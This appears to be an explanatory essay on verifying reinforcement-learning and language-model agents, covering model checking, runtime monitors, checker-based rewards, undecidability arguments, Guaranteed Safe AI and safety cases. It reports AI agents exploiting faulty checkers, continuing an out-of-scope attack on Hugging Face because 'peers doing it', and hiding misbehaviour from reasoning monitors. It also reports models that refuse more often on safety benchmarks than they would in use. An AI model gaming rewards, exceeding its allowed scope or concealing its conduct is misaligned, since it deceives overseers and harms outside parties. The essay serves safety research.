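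A bonus derived from a potential would avoid this loop and still help the three-step planner. But Sorg and colleagues note that work on shaping aims at faster learning of a fixed behaviour, while some of their agents did best by exploring forever. For such agents, the best reward may fail every definition of alignment. Finding that reward also requires a trustworthy measure of success and many simulated lifetimes. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, however, Sorg, Singh and Lewis look for ways to improve the reward while the agent is acting.

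### What to check after training

These results weaken the case for approving an agent only if its reward is aligned. The three-step planner fails with the owner's reward and passes with another, so a reviewer who examined only the rewards would approve the wrong robot. The policy needs its own check against the specification, using the same planning depth and rule for choosing actions as in deployment.

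A margin of the kind that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define does not remove the need to check the robot itself. The default reward guarantees a delivery rate of 0.95 for any robot whose return is within about 1.07 of the optimum. To find out whether a particular robot is that close, the owner has to estimate its return from a model or from test runs, and she could use the same model or runs to estimate the delivery rate directly.

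She should also repeat the check at each new site, using her own reward or specification to measure the result. At the second site, the robot's own return of 93 is the highest available, so she can't detect the problem from it. Where a new outcome is possible, such as returning safely, she has to review her specification before testing anything against it. She should also check again after an upgrade, even if the reward and the site stay the same, because two more steps of planning were enough to stop the deliveries altogether.

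## What can be verified about language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model can serve as the policy in a Markov decision process if a program describes each state in words and extracts an action from the model's reply. In tasks with a few hundred states, the model-checking methods used for ordinary policies work almost unchanged. The agents that companies deploy are harder to verify because they act on long histories and their training often rewards whatever an automatic checker accepts.

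### Model checking a language model's decisions

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked five small open-source models on three tasks. Their program turns a state s into a prompt I(s), sends the prompt to the model f, and extracts an action from the reply with a parser O. The policy is therefore

$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s)))$$

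From there the procedure is the one Gross and Spieker had used for game-playing networks, and Storm computes the probability of a bad outcome.

For comparison, Gross and colleagues checked a network trained by reinforcement learning for each of three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a frisbee by crossing a four-by-four grid of ice that has four holes. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel, and in Stock Market, a trader must not go bankrupt.

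| Task and bad outcome | Five language models | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Taxi: runs out of fuel | 1 for three, 0 for two | 0 |
| Stock Market: goes bankrupt | 0.15 for one, 0 for three, one unfinished after 5 hours | 0 |

The model Mistral, whose zero on Frozen Lake makes it look much safer than the trained network, satisfies the safety requirement by not doing the task, like the delivery robot that always waits. Its policy reaches only four states, and any route to the frisbee passes through at least seven. Its ten transitions are what one would get if the model always answered "up", which would make the agent slide back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes. The two zeros in Taxi are also weak evidence of competence, because those policies reach only 6 and 11 states, compared with 252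 for the trained network, and the prompt did not mention passengers.

Each result holds for one prompt wording, one parser and one choice of random seeds. Fixing the seeds makes the model give the same answer to a prompt every time, but deployed models usually sample their answers. In Crazy Climber, a similar simplification changed the probability of a collision from 1 to 0.

Most of the running time is spent waiting for the model's replies. One model that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours to process 17 states of Frozen Lake. The method also requires the model to decide from the current state alone. An agent that repairs software acts on everything it has read and done so far, so every history counts as a separate state. If each action can have ten results, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after twenty steps.

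### From safe actions to safe tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. The review found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

One obstacle to verification is writing a formula that means what the person intended. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Such translations are usually well formed, so a verifier accepts them and may produce a valid proof about the wrong requirement.

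The most mature alternative is runtime monitoring, in which a program checks each action just before the agent carries it out. In one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. But a guarantee about single actions can say little about the task. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, the monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When one unsafe action was blocked, they often found another. Suppose a monitor catches each unsafe action with probability 0.94, independently of the others, and an agent attempts twenty of them. At least one gets through with probability

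$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 0.71$$

Dantas and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax" and acknowledge that the finding rests on a single study. Their survey is a preprint, and it gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest of four certainty grades. The exact percentages may well change, but the difference between checking actions and checking tasks does not depend on them.

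### Rewards from a checker

Many language models now receive their reward from a program. The program may run tests on code the model wrote, check its proof, or compare its final answer with an answer key. In the simplest case, an attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Developers call these rewards verifiable, which is accurate if the term refers only to what the program checks.

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. If someone mistranslated the theorem into that statement, the original theorem may still be false even though the proof is valid. A test suite establishes only that the code gives the expected results on the inputs tested. Checking an answer against an answer key doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

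Checking only a language model's final answer can miss errors in its reasoning. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, measured these errors by translating the steps of models' written reasoning into logic and checking them with formal tools. The tools disproved 39.3 per cent of the steps where the final answer was correct and 52.4 per cent where it was wrong. Some of these failures may come from faulty translation, so the true share of invalid steps could be lower.

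Cao and colleagues then trained models to write formal checks between their reasoning steps and use the results in later steps. On 500 problems from each of three fields, the number of correct answers rose from 219 to 291 in logic, from 163 to 243 in mathematics and from 166 to 213 in general reasoning. These gains came from training on examples, before any reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward depended on the final answer, its length, the format and the number of calls to the checking tool, but not on whether each step was valid. A model could therefore reach every answer by invalid steps and still earn full reward for correctness.

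### When the checker has a fault

Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of its tasks, and on another 1 per cent its attempts are worthless but pass by exploiting a fault in the checker. About 95 per cent of the passing attempts (20 out of 21) are then genuine solutions, so an engineer who inspected a sample of them would probably think the checker good enough.

Now suppose that with training the honest success rate can rise to 60 per cent at most, while the exploit works on every task. If the model uses the exploit on a share e of its tasks and honest attempts succeed with probability h, the pass rate is

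$$e + (1 - e)h$$

This increases with e whenever h is below 1. The optimal policy therefore always exploits the fault, earning 1 instead of 0.6, and solves nothing. It would do the same even if honest attempts succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

A simple training method could produce the change. In each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce its passing attempts in the same proportions as they occurred. Suppose, generously, that honest success rises to 60 per cent after the first round.

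| Rounds completed | Attempts that exploit the fault | Tasks solved honestly | Pass rate | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 21% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 57% | 62% | 92% |
| 4 | 19% | 49% | 68% | 72% |
| 7 | 52% | 29% | 81% | 36% |
| 10 | 83% | 10% | 93% | 11% |

The pass rate rises in every row, while the number of tasks solved falls from the second row on, which is the Goodhart pattern again. The result also depends on whether the model finds the exploit. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it and training consists of ten million attempts, there is a 99 per cent chance that the exploit never appears and so is never rewarded.

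If an auditor catches an exploit with probability d and gives it a score of 0, the expected score from exploiting is 1 − d, which is below the honest average of 0.6 once d exceeds 0.4. But the model may reach that average by always solving 60 per cent of the tasks and never solving the other 40 per cent. On the tasks it never solves, an honest attempt scores 0, so exploiting has a higher expected score at any d below 1. With d = 0.1, a caught exploit would have to score below −9 for exploiting to do worse on average than an honest attempt.

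Exploits are therefore likely to be most common on tasks that the agent can't solve, including tasks whose tests wrongly reject correct solutions. In an incident that fits this expectation, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and described it as a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes a message in which one agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A single incident can't show how often such exploits occur, and this one occurred in an evaluation rather than in training.

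The same paper cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that monitoring a model's written reasoning helps to detect misbehaviour, but that including the monitor in the training reward can encourage the model to conceal what it is doing. Because the monitor is imperfect, the reward can reinforce misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

### Arguments that no general verifier can exist

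Computability theory shows that no general method can correctly decide, for every AI system, whether it is aligned. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a verifier V could decide correctly, for every program, whether it is aligned. Somebody could then write a program that runs V on its own code, misbehaves if V outputs "aligned", and behaves well if V outputs "misaligned". V is wrong about this program in either case, so no such V exists. Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none have.

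Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines this with a limit on evidence to derive the trilemma that no procedure can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and tractable (it finishes in polynomial time) all at once. Any two are possible. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but may need exponential time. Bounding methods are sound and tractable but leave some aligned systems uncertified. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but unsound.

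Agarwal illustrates the limit on evidence with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its parameter θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that never asks about an input in that interval can't tell them apart. Any n questions leave an unexamined gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

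The example proves less than it seems to, because a verifier that knows the limit of 0.05 can distinguish the two systems by asking about the input 0.05 itself. Agarwal's general bound on the gap avoids this problem by setting the limit after the questions have been chosen. A verifier that can read the system's parameters can look up θ without asking any questions. The argument does apply to an auditor who can only try inputs, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all. For an auditor with access to the weights, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

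Agarwal concedes that undecidability isn't the relevant result for real language models. They have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so they can't carry out every possible computation (they are not Turing-complete). Verifying neural networks is still NP-hard.

Yao (2025) also claims, in *The Alignment Trap*, that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete even if one tolerates a small error. A single harmful input proves a policy unsafe and can be checked quickly, but no comparably short proof of safety is known in general. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Like NP-hard problems, they have no known fast solution. Yao adds that society tolerates less risk from more capable systems, so the permitted error shrinks as verification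 becomes harder. The coNP-completeness claim concerns worst-case inputs and policies flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs.

Another line of work concerns the cost of agreeing on what is wanted. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), a person and an AI system exchange messages until their estimates of an objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. For one task with D possible states, they need on the order of

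$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages, even if both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. If fifty yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10¹⁵. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large task space, because finite samples cover rare, costly states too thinly. A state that turns up once in a million samples has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from 100,000. Nayebi's advice is to direct oversight at the states where safety is at stake instead of spreading it evenly, which is also the idea behind the importance ranking of Pranger and colleagues.

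*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, and the papers by Agarwal and Yao are preprints with no journal or conference listed. Melo and colleagues published in the journal *Scientific Reports*, and a later version of Nayebi's paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference. Rice's theorem and the hardness of neural-network verification are long-established results, so the doubt about the preprints is over how much follows from them.

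### Systems built to be verified

The program that defeats V exists because V has to work for every program, but an engineer who needs a proof about only one system can choose which system to build. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This gives infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction, although it excludes most possible systems.

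One simple construction puts a judge function after a model that is guaranteed to halt. If the judge accepts the model's output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns is therefore acceptable to the judge, whatever the model does. Checking the model itself on every possible prompt would be infeasible, since there are about 10⁹⁶ possible prompts of just 40 bytes.

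Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The default output also matters, because if a delivery robot always chooses the short route and a filter replaces each such choice with "wait", the robot will never break but will also never deliver anything. The proof covers single outputs, so a requirement about whole runs needs a judge that takes the history into account.

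*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* argues that using machines that always halt does not solve the verification problem. It cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, and concludes that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations at once. It accepts that a single fixed system can be verified in principle, though this may require prohibitive resources. Its main concern is an agent that rewrites itself, because no algorithm can decide for every self-modification whether the agent will remain safe.

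An engineer doesn't have to decide every case, though. She can refuse any modification that arrives without a proof, just as the delivery owner can refuse to deploy a retrained robot before checking it, but she will then refuse some safe modifications. According to the paper, every containment method gives up either the generality of the agent's self-modification, a limit on how long verification takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. The paper also argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. This seems too strong where the AI supplies a formal proof, because a small, simple program can check a proof even if finding it took great ability.

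Engineers can often verify a particular system even when the general verification problem is hard in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that model checkers routinely check linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas on systems of moderate size, although the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be even harder than NP-complete. But it argues that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases, and that even a very small failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times.

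### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out the best-known plan for building on these possibilities, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The AI's outputs would be used only after the verifier had produced a proof certificate that others could audit. "Guaranteed" can refer to claims of different strengths. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of a temperature exceeding 15°C is at most 1 per cent. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough.

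Critics object that the proof does not cover the difficult part. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal moves the problem rather than solving it, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that strong guarantees against major AI threats are available in the near term. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its software but none that it would land safely or that a transistor would not fail.

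The reply is that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is sound, meaning that all its claims are true. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. At the icy junction, the owner has her guarantee if the true probability of breaking is between 0.01 and 0.04.

She must still establish that the true value lies within the range. If she relied on attempts without a breakdown, she would need 74 in a row to support a limit of 0.04 at 95 per cent confidence. So the guarantee depends on statistical evidence about the junction and on the assumption that the junction will not change. The reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and this one has the advantage of writing them down where people can inspect them. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still has force for complicated environments, where most of the work would go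 into justifying the model.

Defenders also propose a runtime monitor that checks for errors in the model by comparing its predictions with what happens. If they differ, the monitor hands control to a cautious backup system. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next few steps. For example, if a robot's backup controller can stop within two metres, the verifier may allow any move that leaves more than two metres to the stairwell.

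This works well where stopping is safe. But a language-model agent may send a payment or delete a database in one step, and no backup controller can undo that. The verifier would have to catch such an action beforehand, using a world model that covers its consequences.

Human wishes are harder to model than physical spaces such as stairwells. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that people disagree about what they want, that their wishes change, and that AI systems may change them. It also describes an AI that helps to optimise a protein interaction for a medicine. The work is harmless by present knowledge, but a pathogen discovered later might depend on a similar interaction. A specification of "no harm" would therefore need facts that nobody has yet. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the public could help to set the specification by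 deliberating about acceptable risks. Deliberation might settle who decides on a limit, but a limit on casualties or temperature is much easier to formalise than a general ban on harm. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks most promising for narrow uses with measurable dangers.

### Verifying while the agent learns

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, suggests that the agent should learn the world model while it learns to act. He considers training first and verifying afterwards too brittle for changing environments. His example is a warehouse robot that discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely taken it and has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that tracks how well the data cover each part of the model would mark the shortcut as uncertified.

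For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange proposes that a language model write a new world model as a program, which a model checker such as Storm then tests against the specification. A successful check could also serve as a reward for training the language model, but this would bring back the problem of faulty checkers in a new form. A warehouse is easier to prove safe if the program omits its forklifts, so a language model rewarded for successful proofs could learn to leave them out. The reward would therefore also have to depend on how well the program predicts what the robot observes. Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

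### Safety cases instead of proofs

Developers mostly test models, invite outsiders to look for unsafe behaviour, and correct what they find. They also filter prompts, outputs and actions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects evidence against relying on any one of these methods. It cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so such models may look safer in tests than they are in use.

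A safety case combines imperfect evidence of this kind into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The author divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, which can include proofs where they are available.

A safety case for a training run might claim that the run will cause no serious harm outside its test environment. It could rest on four smaller claims: the agents can't reach outside systems, a monitor will notice if they try, staff will stop the run in time, and faults in the checker are too rare to shape what the model learns. If each claim has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 20 per cent. A reviewer should ask which claims could fail without serious harm because the others hold, and whether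 one cause could make several fail at once. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent cited other agents' participation as a reason to continue, so a safety case can't assume that agents fail independently.

A developer can directly test the claim about the checker. If an auditor examines 299 randomly chosen passing attempts and finds no exploit, this supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of passes are exploits. But the audit would have about a three in four chance of missing an exploit that accounts for one pass in 1,000. At the growth rate in the table, that exploit would make up more than half of all attempts about 14 rounds later. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit throughout training, and should specify in the safety case what result will stop the run.
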